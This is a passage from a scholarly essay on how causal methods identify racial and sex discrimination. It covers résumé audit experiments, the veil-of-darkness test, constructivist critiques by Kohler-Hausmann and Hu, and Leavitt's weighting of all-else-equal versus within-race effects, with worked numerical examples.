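The other design compares people within one racial group who differ in some element of race, such as skin tone. Wasow's lecture slides on the article describe research in which skin tone accounted for more economic variation than racial categories did in Haiti, where most people identify as Black. The categories played a larger role in Guatemala. These associations don't establish causal effects, but they suggest that a single variable for race can miss important differences among people who share a category.

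For the first design, Wasow and Sen call the treatment a signal rather than a perception, because a researcher controls the name on a résumé but not how the recruiter interprets it. The difference affects the size of the estimate. Suppose 20% of recruiters notice no racial difference between two names, and the callback gap across all recruiters is 2 percentage points. If the names matter only through perceived race, the whole gap comes from the other 80%, so the gap among them is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 percentage points. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, urges researchers to measure how differently decision-makers perceive the people they compare.

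Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, welcomed an early version of the argument but doubted that these studies manipulate race or even its elements. On this view, they change the conditions in which people encounter race. That seems right about the résumé experiments, since printing a different name on a résumé doesn't change any part of anyone's race.

### Signals

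Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, keeps race and its signals apart. The scheme has three variables:

C → S → Y

C is the category, such as Black or white. S is the signal, such as the name on the résumé, and Y is the outcome, such as a callback. Suppose a Black applicant would have the name s and a white applicant the name s′. With the rest of the résumé unchanged, the effect of race by way of the signal is

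P(Y = 1 | do(S = s′)) − P(Y = 1 | do(S = s))

The researcher changes S to learn about C, and this restricts the values that S can take. An ordinary intervention can set a variable to any value because it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Here, however, recruiters respond to names because names are correlated with race outside the experiment. If everyone in a society got their name by lottery, a recruiter could infer nothing about race from a name. The researcher therefore has to replace the name with one that the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of the other group. Exchanging one distinctively Black name for another would also change S, but any difference in callbacks would be an effect of names alone.

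Researchers need evidence about the society to choose the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan combined birth records with a survey of which race people associated with each name. The records showed that Maurice and Jerome were disproportionately African-American names, but respondents did not perceive them that way, so the researchers did not use them.

Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see whether its price goes up, but a seller could list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. The drop in offers shows the value of authenticity because the painting would have had that listing if it had been a forgery. This does not mean that authenticity is only a listing. Weinberger likewise treats race as a status that people have in a society and that others detect through signals.

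On this account, the researcher can use any signal of race, provided that no other signal reveals the applicant's race. Changing the applicant's name would achieve little if the recruiter could still infer race from the applicant's neighbourhood or college.

A researcher can also block a signal instead of changing it. In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops during the day with the disparity at night. They assumed that officers could not see a driver's race in the dark before stopping the car, so the nighttime disparity provides an estimate of the disparity without discrimination. A larger disparity in daylight is evidence that officers take race into account.

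Suppose drivers from B make up 300 of 1,000 stops in darkness and 360 of 1,000 in daylight. The odds that a stopped driver is from B are 300/700 = 0.43 in darkness and 360/640 = 0.56 in daylight, so the daylight odds are 1.31 times as high. If the same mix of people is on the road and they drive the same way, the stop rate for B's drivers relative to A's is 31% higher when officers can see them. The calculation does not require the number of drivers in each group, which police records seldom show.

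The weak point of the veil-of-darkness test is its assumption that only visibility changes between daylight and darkness. Commuters and night-shift workers may differ in race, so comparing the same evening hour in summer and winter is safer. The test would also understate discrimination if street lighting let officers see drivers at night, or if officers guessed a driver's race from the car or the neighbourhood. A ratio of 1 therefore does not rule out discrimination by a police force.

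### Weinberger's quarrel with the other accounts

Weinberger argues that Greiner and Rubin's account depends too much on who perceives race and when. In a résumé experiment, researchers don't need to know how many people were on the hiring committee or when each noticed the name. Greiner and Rubin have a good answer because they can treat the firm as the decision-maker, and because timing matters mostly outside experiments, where researchers have to decide which variables to hold constant.

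Another criticism applies to causal graphs in which race affects hiring through both qualifications and the recruiter's response. If an analyst replaces "race" in such a graph with "this recruiter's perception of race", the path through qualifications makes no sense, because the recruiter did not affect the applicant's schooling. Greiner and Rubin could reply that they meant to measure only the recruiter's response, but then perceived race cannot replace race when explaining the whole hiring gap.

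Their case is stronger when the employer is mistaken about an applicant's race. Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant in the false belief that he is Black. Weinberger's model requires signals to track race accurately, and Weinberger accepts the potentially controversial consequence that this applicant has not suffered racial discrimination. Yet the employer reasoned exactly as he would have about a Black applicant. The fictitious people in résumé experiments have no race either, and the experiments still seem to detect discrimination. Weinberger regards mistaken cases as aberrant and can add that the experiments are informative only because names track race elsewhere. That explains why the experiments matter, but it doesn't explain why the employer's mistake should excuse him.

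Weinberger objects to Wasow and Sen's account because calling a name part of race does not explain why a researcher replaces it with one particular kind of name. But Wasow and Sen do give a rule for this, which is to choose elements that are both changeable and closely associated with race. They use the example of surnames. About 90% of people called Washington are Black and 98% of people called Yoder are white, while Jefferson is a weaker cue at 75% Black. This rule is close to Weinberger's requirement that the signal track the category. Their account also covers skin tone within a group, which can affect how people treat someone without suggesting a different category. It applies to more kinds of study than Weinberger's account, though Weinberger's describes a résumé experiment more clearly.

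### What else a name conveys

Recruiters can infer more than race from a name. In one set of ratings, raters were 16 points less likely to believe that a person had a master's degree when they perceived the person's name as entirely Black rather than entirely white. They were also 29 points less likely to think the person responsible and 26 points less likely to think the person trustworthy. Surnames can also suggest that someone is foreign. The economist Philip Oreopoulos found in 2011 that immigrants with Asian surnames got fewer callbacks than immigrants with English ones, and employers may have been reacting to race, expected language difficulties, or both. The same ambiguity affects tests that change the names in prompts to language models.

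Only some of these findings undermine the experiments. If a recruiter perceives an applicant as Black and therefore assumes that she has less education, the experiment is right to count the result as an effect of perceived race. The problem arises when a name suggests poverty independently of race, as some white names do. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their study. The ratings cannot show whether names suggested class directly or through race, because raters' beliefs about a name's bearer were closely correlated with the race they perceived.

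The usual remedy is to state the other information outright. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* describes a study by Daniel Butler and David Broockman in which state legislators received letters from constituents. Legislators might guess a writer's party from the writer's race, so some letters named the party, and any remaining difference could not come from that guess. This works for facts the researcher thinks to include. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make the more basic objection that perceptions of race and of other relevant features are often partly made up of one another.

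Weinberger agrees that some situations contain too many signals to separate. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman performed Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton's sex did her no harm, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fairer test might have the man smile less, but the researchers would then also have to adjust his tone, his clothes and everything else that an audience interprets differently depending on sex. Weinberger holds that when the list of adjustments has no end, the causal question no longer has a clear meaning.

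A written application is near the other extreme, since the researcher decides everything on the page. A job interview falls in between. Weinberger concedes that even for written applications, the method cannot settle where race ends and class begins, because the researcher has to decide that before choosing the names.

### What a positive result supports

Kline and colleagues' experiment directly supports one causal claim, that the employers would have contacted more of the applicants with distinctively Black names if the same applications had carried distinctively white names. Random assignment makes this claim very secure. Calling the difference an effect of race also assumes that employers responded to the race the names suggested, and not to class or familiarity. The National Research Council prefers to describe the quantity of interest as the effect of discriminatory behaviour based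 on race, which treats the employer's conduct as the cause.

The result does not show the employer's reasons. The NBER summary mentions both prejudice and a belief that race signals lower productivity. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2021), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that such beliefs may be false. Fewer than 7% of the economics papers in their review considered this possibility. The remedy depends on the reason, because better information might correct a false belief but would do little about prejudice.

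The experiment also does not measure how much of an actual hiring gap comes from discrimination, because the size of the effect depends partly on the mix of applicants the researcher chooses. A recruiter who selected at the screening tool's rates, and responded only to group and experience, would produce a gap of 10 points if all the applicants had experience, 7.5 points if half did, and 6.5 points if the applications had B's mix.

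A negative result is equally uninformative about the overall gap. If the employer's decisions depended only on experience and work records, identical applications from A and B would have identical chances and the experiment would find no effect, but B's real applicants would still have a selection rate 21.5 points below A's. The experiment cannot show whether schools, earlier employers or family responsibilities produced the differences in their records, or whether the employer is right to give those records so much weight.

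In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a better résumé brought fewer additional callbacks to applicants with African-American names than to applicants with white names. People who expect that treatment have less reason to pay for training, so some of the difference in qualifications between Black and white applicants could be an effect of how employers respond to race. A résumé experiment cannot detect this effect because the researcher writes the qualifications.

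## The objection that race and sex cannot be separated from what makes them up

A researcher who sends out one résumé under two names usually says that race varied while everything else stayed the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no experiment could fit this description. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes around New York in white make-up. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for collateral or identification. Kohler-Hausmann, a sociologist and law professor, accepts that such a manipulation is possible but disputes the usual account of what it changes.

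### What race consists of

Kohler-Hausmann's argument depends on constructivism, the view that racial categories come from history and not from biology. Slavery, immigration law and segregated housing turned certain physical features into marks of social standing, and institutions still treat people according to those features. On this view, race consists partly in how a society decides who gets which schooling, who lives in which neighbourhoods and who is treated with suspicion. In a causal graph, these things appear as effects of race. But an analyst who holds them fixed to isolate race is left with skin colour and other markers, which would have little social significance on their own.

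Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects a country. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to hold constant the two countries' histories, languages and institutions, and it is unclear what would still differ between them.

The relation between race and these social facts is therefore supposed to be constitutive. When a spoon breaks a glass, the blow comes before the break and causes it. The glass's molecular structure also helps explain the break, but it does not cause the glass to be fragile, because being fragile consists in having that structure. Kohler-Hausmann interprets "the officer let me off because I am white" in the same way. On this reading, being white in the United States consists partly in being presumed law-abiding, and this explains the officer's leniency.

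### Capes on the pavement

Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island whose people are either Royals or non-Royals. Royals wear purple capes, carry sticks and hold the best jobs, and non-Royals step off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist might ask whether people would still make way for a walker if only the walker's cape and stick were different. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this question does not help the anthropologist recognise that the custom debases non-Royals. Changing the cape also changes a great deal else, because it changes whether onlookers believe they are seeing a Royal. To understand the custom, the anthropologist has to learn what it means to be a Royal on the island.

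Weinberger replies that giving a non-Royal a cape and stick is still "a perfectly good test" of whether people on that pavement treat the two groups differently. An anthropologist who did not know whether Royals got different treatment would need to run this test, though the result would not explain why Royals are privileged or settle whether a legislator should ban the custom.

Weinberger's reply succeeds for the pavement example. Kohler-Hausmann lists two innocent explanations that the anthropologist has to rule out, that people are adjusting to a narrow pavement or that some of them happen to like walking in the road. Suppose 90 of 100 people step aside for a stranger with a cape and stick, and 10 of 100 step aside for the same stranger without them. Neither explanation predicts that difference. The anthropologist would still need to study the island to learn whether the 90 acted from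 reverence, fear or good manners.

The test also does not reduce being a Royal to wearing a cape. For Weinberger, the cape has an effect only because islanders treat it as a sign of a status that exists apart from the cape. Kohler-Hausmann likewise says that the cape changes which status people perceive. They agree about how the cape affects people on the pavement but disagree about whether a counterfactual of this kind can identify discrimination.

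### Discrimination as a thick concept

The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "thick" for ethical concepts that describe and evaluate at once. Calling an act brutal condemns it and also says something about what happened, whereas calling it bad only condemns it. Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is a thick concept, and that an act or practice is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires a theory of fair treatment and knowledge of how the category works in a particular society. Kohler-Hausmann deliberately supplies neither, so the definition alone cannot settle a disputed case.

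*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* uses an example to show why a counterfactual alone might not be enough to identify discrimination. An admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is unfair, and a rejected applicant would have been admitted with different earlobes. But earlobes don't affect anyone's standing in the rest of society, so this is not the kind of wrong that anti-discrimination laws exist to prevent. It would become that kind of wrong if schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics.

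Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar point about a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions. The plaintiffs' expert described an Asian-American applicant whose 25% chance of admission would have been more than 36% if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than 95% if it had treated him as African-American. Someone could accept all these figures and still deny that they identify a discriminatory wrong.

These cases show that an outcome can depend on a trait without being discriminatory, but not that discrimination can occur without such dependence. Weinberger argues that a person's complaint of racial discrimination is weaker if she would have been treated similarly had she been of another race.

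Both sides rely on the difference between racial discrimination and mere dislike. Kohler-Hausmann says there is no special reason to forbid an employer from acting on an aversion to one skin colour without an account of what race means in a society. Weinberger says nobody could distinguish an employer who rejects an applicant because of her race from one who simply dislikes her without some causal notion of race. Both points seem right. A causal test can identify the trait an employer responded to, and a social and moral account can explain why responding to that trait is a special kind of wrong.

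### Sex and modularity

In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal graphs and challenge the assumption of modularity. They first illustrate the problem using the example of religion, which few people consider inborn. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection. Modularity allows an analyst to model sending all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, while assuming that "Catholic" keeps its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd, because practices like Mass make Catholicism what it is.

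Their claim is about the category as a whole, and they accept that one person's case is different. For example, a Catholic called Clara may not have been to Mass since she was six, and someone can tell an employer that. Likewise, one woman can apply to a mathematics department without changing what it means to be a woman. But if women and men in general applied to the same departments, mathematics would no longer be a "male-y thing", and sex would have a different social meaning.

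Plečko and Bareinboim's model of Berkeley admissions attributes the whole gap between men and women to men applying to science more often. The model therefore predicts no gap if men and women applied to science at the same rate. This prediction relies on modularity, which here means assuming that a change in where people apply would not change how admissions committees treat them. But committees might respond to the new applicants by favouring men by 3 percentage points, and the gap would then be 3 points.

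That would be an ordinary causal reaction, and researchers could look for it in departments whose mix of applicants has changed. The constructivist objection would remain even if committees treated applicants as before, because "sex" would no longer refer to the category the analyst set out to study. A causal modeller might ask which prediction would then be wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the analyst wants to know whether admissions were discriminatory in a world where mathematics is a male subject. That may not depend on how committees would treat women if mathematics were not a male subject. This is a good reason to distrust counterfactuals that rearrange a whole society, but a much weaker reason to distrust those that change one application.

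It is also unclear how much must change before a category becomes a different one. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* lists academic departments among the things that make a university what it is, yet a university that closes its classics department is still the same university. If sex likewise remains the same category after a small change in who studies what, a model that makes such a change may be accurate enough. The paper does not explain how to decide which features are constitutive, and it leaves open whether papal infallibility is constitutive of Catholicism.

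Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still use models. They propose diagrams that show which social facts make up a category, so that people can ask how the category's meaning would change if those facts changed. Other researchers accept the constructivist premise but try to keep causal models, either by treating race as a summary of lower-level facts or, like Leavitt, by defending the effect of race as a composite.

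### What a prosecutor perceives

Studies of perceived race seem to avoid the problem, because they change only what a decision-maker believes about someone. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* asks what that belief contains. In its main example, a prosecutor reads a file and decides whether to bring charges. Write Y for the decision (1 if the prosecutor files charges), b and w for perceiving the arrested person as Black or white, and x for the rest of the file, such as the number of prior arrests. The usual estimand is the average difference

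E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

Suppose the prosecutor also forms a belief about whether the person is poor. If that belief is part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who wants to measure the whole effect of the perception has to let the belief vary with race, because holding it constant would remove part of the treatment. If the belief is separate from the perception, the researcher should control for it as a possible confounder. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that some researchers control for features that those researchers themselves seem to regard as part of perceiving race. They think the best explanation is that these researchers hold an unstated moral view about which similarities entitle two people to the same treatment. They object that the researchers present this view as a statistical decision.

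Psychological research suggests that perceptions of race are linked to perceptions of behavior and status. People are more likely to see a shove as violent if the person shoving is Black rather than white, and more likely to classify someone as white if that person is wearing high-status clothes.

A researcher must therefore distinguish the cue from the belief it produces. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. A pointed hat and a warty nose might lead onlookers to believe only that a woman weighs less than a duck, the society's official test for witches. Or they might make onlookers see a witch casting a spell where they would otherwise see a woman waving a branch and talking to herself. The anthropologist doesn't have to believe in witches to find out by experiment which of these happens.

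The same arrest record can also mean different things for members of different groups. Suppose police arrest members of group A for 10% of their offences and members of group B for 20%. Two prior arrests then suggest about 20 offences by a member of A, but only about 10 by a member of B. One prosecutor might charge both at the same rate because their records are equal, while another might charge the member of B less often because that person has probably committed fewer offences. A standard study would report the second prosecutor's decisions as discrimination against A, although the data are not enough to determine which prosecutor is fairer.

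This question arises in studies of prosecutors' charging decisions. Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their alleged offences, prior arrests and other recorded facts matched. They concluded that perceived race had limited effects in the jurisdiction they studied. Another study, of misdemeanours, found that prosecutors charged white people at a higher rate than Black people with matching records. On the usual interpretation, this is discrimination against white defendants. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that nobody can draw this conclusion without first saying how prosecutors ought to interpret an arrest record, given what they know about policing.

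They propose rewriting the estimand as

E[Y(b bx) − Y(w wx)]

where bx means x prior arrests on the record of someone the prosecutor perceives as Black, and wx means the same for someone perceived as white. They omit the comma because the prosecutor perceives one person with a record, not a race and a record separately. In their comparison, someone who reads the word "effect" does not respond to the letter "e" and then to "ffect".

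The new formula is still a difference between two potential outcomes. A researcher who changes the race on a file and leaves the number of arrests alone would get the same result under either formula. The argument therefore changes what the result means without showing that it is undefined. This fits *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, which denies that empirical tests of discrimination are impossible or misguided. Kohler-Hausmann also calls audit studies, which include the résumé experiments, important and valuable. On this account, these studies are persuasive because most people already agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response whatever their race.

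That agreement can break down. If a man and a woman wear identical skirts to job interviews and the man gets fewer offers, people will disagree about whether the employers discriminated by sex. Even with identical résumés, a researcher has to choose which credentials to list. If both applicants have an ordinary high-school diploma, an employer who knows about segregated schooling might assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. A diploma from a well-known and mostly white school might prompt different assumptions.

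In a Phenomenal World (2019) essay, Hu asks who the white counterpart of a Black applicant called Jamal would be. He could be a Greg with the same résumé, or a Greg whose résumé reflects the fewer obstacles he would probably have faced in feeling safe at school, taking a college entrance test and getting into advanced English. A path-specific analysis that counts those obstacles as unfair requires an employer to treat Jamal like the second Greg. The same hiring decision could therefore pass a test based on one Greg and fail a test based on the other.

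### Whether causal facts depend on moral ones

In the abstract of "Normative Facts and Causal Structure" on PhilPeople, Hu has since defended the stronger claim that what race and sex cause depends partly on moral and political facts. The argument centres on the puzzle of how audit studies reveal the causal significance of race and sex. Another abstract on the site contends that attempts to settle whether sex caused an outcome beg the question. Hu makes a related point in a 2020 Phenomenal World essay, arguing that direct and indirect effects of race are ambiguous until someone has said what race is and what makes racial discrimination wrong.

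The examples above support a weaker claim, that moral views help determine which causal question to ask. Suppose the screening tool responds only to experience and work records. Changing the group on B's applications then has no effect, but giving B's applicants A's share of unbroken work records at each level of experience raises their selection rate by 6.5 points. Someone who thinks that having to take breaks from work is part of belonging to B may call those 6.5 points an effect of group membership, and someone else may say that membership has no effect, but they can agree on both results. To support the stronger claim, Hu would need a case in which people agree on the exact change being made but get different answers because they disagree about what is fair.

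Weinberger's position is close to the weaker claim. Once a society has decided which categories to protect, an experiment can test for discrimination based on them. Weinberger concedes that value-free facts do not always determine which comparison to make, as when an employer fires a man for being married to a man.

A court that hears only causal evidence may never discuss these moral choices. Hu suggests in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* that this is part of the appeal of causal evidence, because people who disagree about what is fair can still agree on a simplified empirical analysis. Experts then argue about which variables to control for, and a judge may not realise that they are also arguing about fairness.

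### Whether the objection reaches descriptive audits

An auditor who reports that the screening tool selected 28.5% of group B's applicants does not have to imagine any of them in another group, so the argument about modularity does not apply. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also complain that research on algorithmic fairness pays very little attention to what a group is. That criticism applies to any audit that sorts people into groups.

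The lawsuit over traffic stops in Alamance County shows how a count can fail for this reason. One of the government's experts hired two observers to sit in parked cars, note which drivers broke traffic laws and record which of them looked Hispanic. According to Kohler-Hausmann, the judge excluded the evidence because the observers had no stated standard for who counted as Hispanic. The judge considered similar studies of African-American drivers more reliable, apparently assuming observers could easily recognise those drivers. A constructivist would say that both classifications depend on social practices, even if one seems more obvious.

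The employer's form also needs a rule for classifying applicants who have one parent from each group. Suppose 100 of A's 1,000 applicants are in this position, and the tool selected 30 of them. If the employer counted them as members of B, A would have 470 selections among 900 applicants (52.2%) and B would have 315 among 1,100 (28.6%). The gap would be 23.6 points instead of 21.5. Each figure is correct under its own rule, so the auditor should state which rule was used and, if possible, report the applicants with mixed parentage separately.

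The objection also affects how an auditor describes adjusted figures. An auditor who calls the 15 points that go with different experience "race-neutral" assumes that access to experience is not part of what it means to belong to B. If employers have long kept members of B out of the relevant jobs, a constructivist will reject that assumption. The auditor can avoid making it by describing the 15 points as "associated with different experience".

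Calibration needs similar care. Hu argues in another abstract on PhilPeople that a calibrated score need not mean the same thing in every group, as people often say it does, because real people belong to many groups at once. Suppose a score of 7 goes with a 70% chance of doing the job well in both A and B. Among people in B with that score, the chance could be 80% for women and 60% for men, with equal numbers of each. The score would then understate the prospects of B's women and overstate those of B's men, and an auditor who recorded only membership in A or B would not detect either error.

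## Causal effects of race as a composite category

If belonging to group B consists partly in having fewer chances to gain experience, a comparison that holds experience fixed leaves out part of what it means to belong to B. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that such a comparison does not measure the effect of race as a social category. Two recent proposals accept that race is socially constituted but still say it has causal effects. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* treats race as a variable at a higher level of description than the features that make it up. Leavitt asks how decision-makers respond to people who differ in race and also in the traits that usually go with it.

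### Red objects and a pecking bird

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* starts from the principle that a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes her worse treatment, so if race caused nothing, nobody could suffer it. Another version of the paper extends the principle to gender and other protected attributes.

The paper explains its framework using a bird that pecks at red objects. A detailed, low-level model of the bird's behaviour might record the exact shade of each object, such as scarlet, crimson or navy. A simpler, high-level model records only whether each object is red or not red. An alignment between the two models specifies which low-level variables make up each high-level variable and which low-level values count as each high-level value. Here scarlet and crimson count as red, and navy counts as not red.

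The simpler model is causally consistent with the detailed one if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Write τ for the translation from the detailed model to the simple one. Then, for every shade s,

τ(result of setting the shade to s) = result of setting the colour to τ(s)

If someone paints a navy object scarlet, the bird pecks at it. In the simple model, the object changes from not red to red, and the model also predicts a peck. Crimson paint gives the same result, so this alignment is consistent. If the bird pecked at scarlet objects but not at crimson ones, setting the colour to red would have no single result and the alignment would fail.

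Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the relation between them is constitutive rather than causal, and they are not rival causes of the bird's peck. "Red" is the more informative explanation of the peck, because the bird would have pecked at a crimson object too.

The same distinction provides a reply to the modularity objection. If an analyst draws an arrow from "red" to "scarlet", changing one while leaving the other alone makes no sense. In the simple model, shade is not a separate variable, so there is no such arrow to delete. Modularity has to hold only between variables at the same level, such as an object's colour and its size.

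### Which entries on a résumé belong to race

The low-level variables on a résumé are its entries, such as the name, address, schools and past jobs. Suppose a researcher aligns race with the name alone, counting Emily and Greg as white names and Lakisha and Jamal as Black names. If recruiters call back 10% of applicants with either white name and 6.5% with either Black name, the alignment is consistent, and race in this sense lowers callbacks by 3.5 percentage points. But if recruiters call back 3% of Lakishas and 10% of Jamals, setting race to Black has no single effect on callbacks. The recruiters may be responding to sex as well, in which case the researcher would need to add sex to the model as a separate variable.

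An experiment can therefore test whether an alignment is consistent, but several alignments may pass. Take the version of the screening tool that uses experience and work records but not the group field. One auditor aligns group with the group field alone, so changing group has no effect. Another thinks that breaks from work are part of what it means to belong to B, and so aligns A with files that have A in the group field and an unbroken work record, and B with files that have B in the field and a broken record. Among experienced applicants, the tool selects 80% of the files aligned with A and 40% of those aligned with B, so under this alignment group has an effect of 40 percentage points.

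The auditors agree about how the tool behaves but not about what belongs to the group, and each must write this judgement down in the alignment. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* argues that people can then challenge such assumptions on moral or empirical grounds. It also argues that different assumptions lead to different views of when discrimination occurs, but the framework does not determine which assumptions are right.

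It also leaves "setting group to B" ambiguous. The second auditor's alignment omits half of B's experienced applicants, because their records are unbroken. The auditor could count them as B too, but the tool selects 80% of them and 40% of the others, so setting group to B would no longer have a single result. Xia and Bareinboim, in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, describe this as a major limitation of most existing definitions of causal abstraction, which fail when low-level changes with different effects count as the same high-level change. This will usually happen with race, since members of a racial group differ in most of the features that constructivists regard as part of race.

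One solution is for the auditor to state how common each kind of member is in each group. Three quarters of A's experienced applicants and half of B's have unbroken records, so their average selection rates are 70% and 60%, and the effect of group is 10 percentage points. The auditor has then replaced a typical member of each group with a distribution of members.

### A family of effects

Leavitt builds a framework on distributions of this kind. One motivating example is a 2010 study by Claire Adida and colleagues, which sent French employers applications from people of Senegalese origin and varied only the religion signalled on the résumé. Employers were less likely to respond positively to the apparent Muslim than to the apparent Christian. But French public debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither. It isolated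 religion by comparing two applicants who were each unusual for their religious category.

Suppose 2,000 recruiters each read one file, which a researcher assigns at random. The files show only group and experience, in the same numbers as the screening tool's original table, and the recruiters select at the table's rates. Write ȳ(g, e) for the selection rate if every recruiter read a file with group g and experience e. Leavitt defines two extreme effects, here written as A minus B:

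All-else-equal effect: Σₑ r(e) [ȳ(A, e) − ȳ(B, e)]

Within-race effect: Σₑ q_A(e) ȳ(A, e) − Σₑ q_B(e) ȳ(B, e)

In the all-else-equal effect, r is a single mix of experience for both groups. In the within-race effect, q_A and q_B are the groups' own mixes. Across all 2,000 files, 45% show experience, so the results are:

All-else-equal: 0.45 × (70 − 60) + 0.55 × (20 − 15) = 4.5 + 2.75 = 7.25 points

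Within-race: (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20) − (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 15) = 50 − 28.5 = 21.5 points

The within-race effect is also the average difference when we compare each of A's files with each of B's:

| A's file | B's file | Share of comparisons | Difference in selection rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Experienced | 18% | 10 points | 1.8 |
| Experienced | Inexperienced | 42% | 55 points | 23.1 |
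| Inexperienced | Experienced | 12% | −40 points | −4.8 |
| Inexperienced | Inexperienced | 28% | 5 points | 1.4 |

Comparisons between files with the same experience contribute only 3.2 of the 21.5 points. The rest comes from comparing files that differ in both group and experience.

Mixed effects fall between the two extremes, holding some traits fixed and letting others vary with race. In a study of police use of force, a researcher might hold fixed whether a civilian openly carries a weapon, which can justify force, but let dress and neighbourhood vary. The Institute of Medicine's definition of disparities in health care also leads to a mixed effect, because it holds patients' health fixed but not their income.

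"All else" covers only the traits on the researcher's list. If the files also showed work records, and recruiters responded only to experience and work records, the all-else-equal effect would be zero. The 7.25 points would then be a mixed effect, which holds experience fixed but lets work records vary. The within-race effect would still be 21.5 points.

A single mix for both groups can also represent each badly. Leavitt imagines a prosecutor reading arrest files. Among Black arrestees, 60% come from a disadvantaged neighbourhood and have a long record, 35% have one of these features and 5% have neither. Among white arrestees, 5% have both features, 35% have one and 60% have neither. If a researcher uses only the combinations common in both groups, the comparison covers 35% of each. A mix that covers more people has to include combinations that are rare in one group or the other.

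### Why one randomisation is enough

Researchers who run résumé experiments usually give both groups the same mix of other traits, and many defend this as necessary to avoid confounding. Leavitt argues that they conflate two conditions, unit-blindness and profile-blindness, and that only unit-blindness is needed for an unbiased estimate. An assignment is unit-blind if every decision-maker has the same chance of receiving each kind of file. It is profile-blind if a file's other traits don't affect its chance of being assigned a given race.

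To prove this, suppose n of N recruiters receive a certain kind of file. Each recruiter has a chance of n/N of being one of them, so the expected number of selections among those who receive it is n/N times the number if all N recruiters read that kind of file. Dividing by n gives the selection rate if all N read it. The observed rate in each cell is therefore an unbiased estimate of ȳ for that kind of file. A weighted sum of these rates is also unbiased if the researcher fixes the weights in advance and the experiment includes every kind of file with a positive weight. The proof does not require A's and B's files to have the same mix of experience.

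Profile-blindness matters only if the researcher takes the weights from the design, as most do. In the experiment above, 67% of the experienced files and 36% of the others belong to A, so subtracting B's overall selection rate from A's gives the within-race effect. If half the files at each level of experience belonged to A, the same subtraction would give the all-else-equal effect. But the researcher can recover both effects from either experiment by reweighting the four combinations of race and experience.

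Few researchers seem to treat the weights as a choice. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint experiments, in which respondents judge profiles with several randomly varied traits. In 88% of the articles, the researchers gave all values of each trait the same probability, and in fewer than 4% they gave a theoretical reason for their distribution in the main text.

### Campaign speeches in Spanish

The reanalysis concerning Hispanic voters, mentioned earlier, shows how much the weights can matter. In an experiment that Marques Zárate and colleagues published in 2024, Hispanic adults in the United States heard a speech by a fictional state representative. A written introduction identified him as either Josh Martin, who was white, or Josué Martínez, who was Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. One actor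 recorded all versions. Respondents rated the candidate on an index from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, voting intention and whether they felt represented.

Leavitt took the weights for the two Spanish versions from real campaigns. Between 2010 and 2018, 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House of Representatives aired advertisements in Spanish.

| | American accent | Native accent |
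|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Share of all these candidates | 48% | 52% |

The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic is −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.03. It is close to zero because respondents gave the two candidates nearly identical ratings whenever the accent was the same. The within-race effect is 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15. The rounded averages in the table reproduce it:

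(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

The native accent raised both candidates' ratings by 0.13 or 0.14, and real Hispanic candidates have that accent far more often than non-Hispanic candidates do. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do reward a Hispanic candidate if he speaks the way most Hispanic candidates do when they campaign in Spanish. A sceptic could say that the same ratings show a preference for good Spanish and none about ethnicity. The data fit both descriptions, and choosing between them depends on whether the accent is part of being Hispanic.

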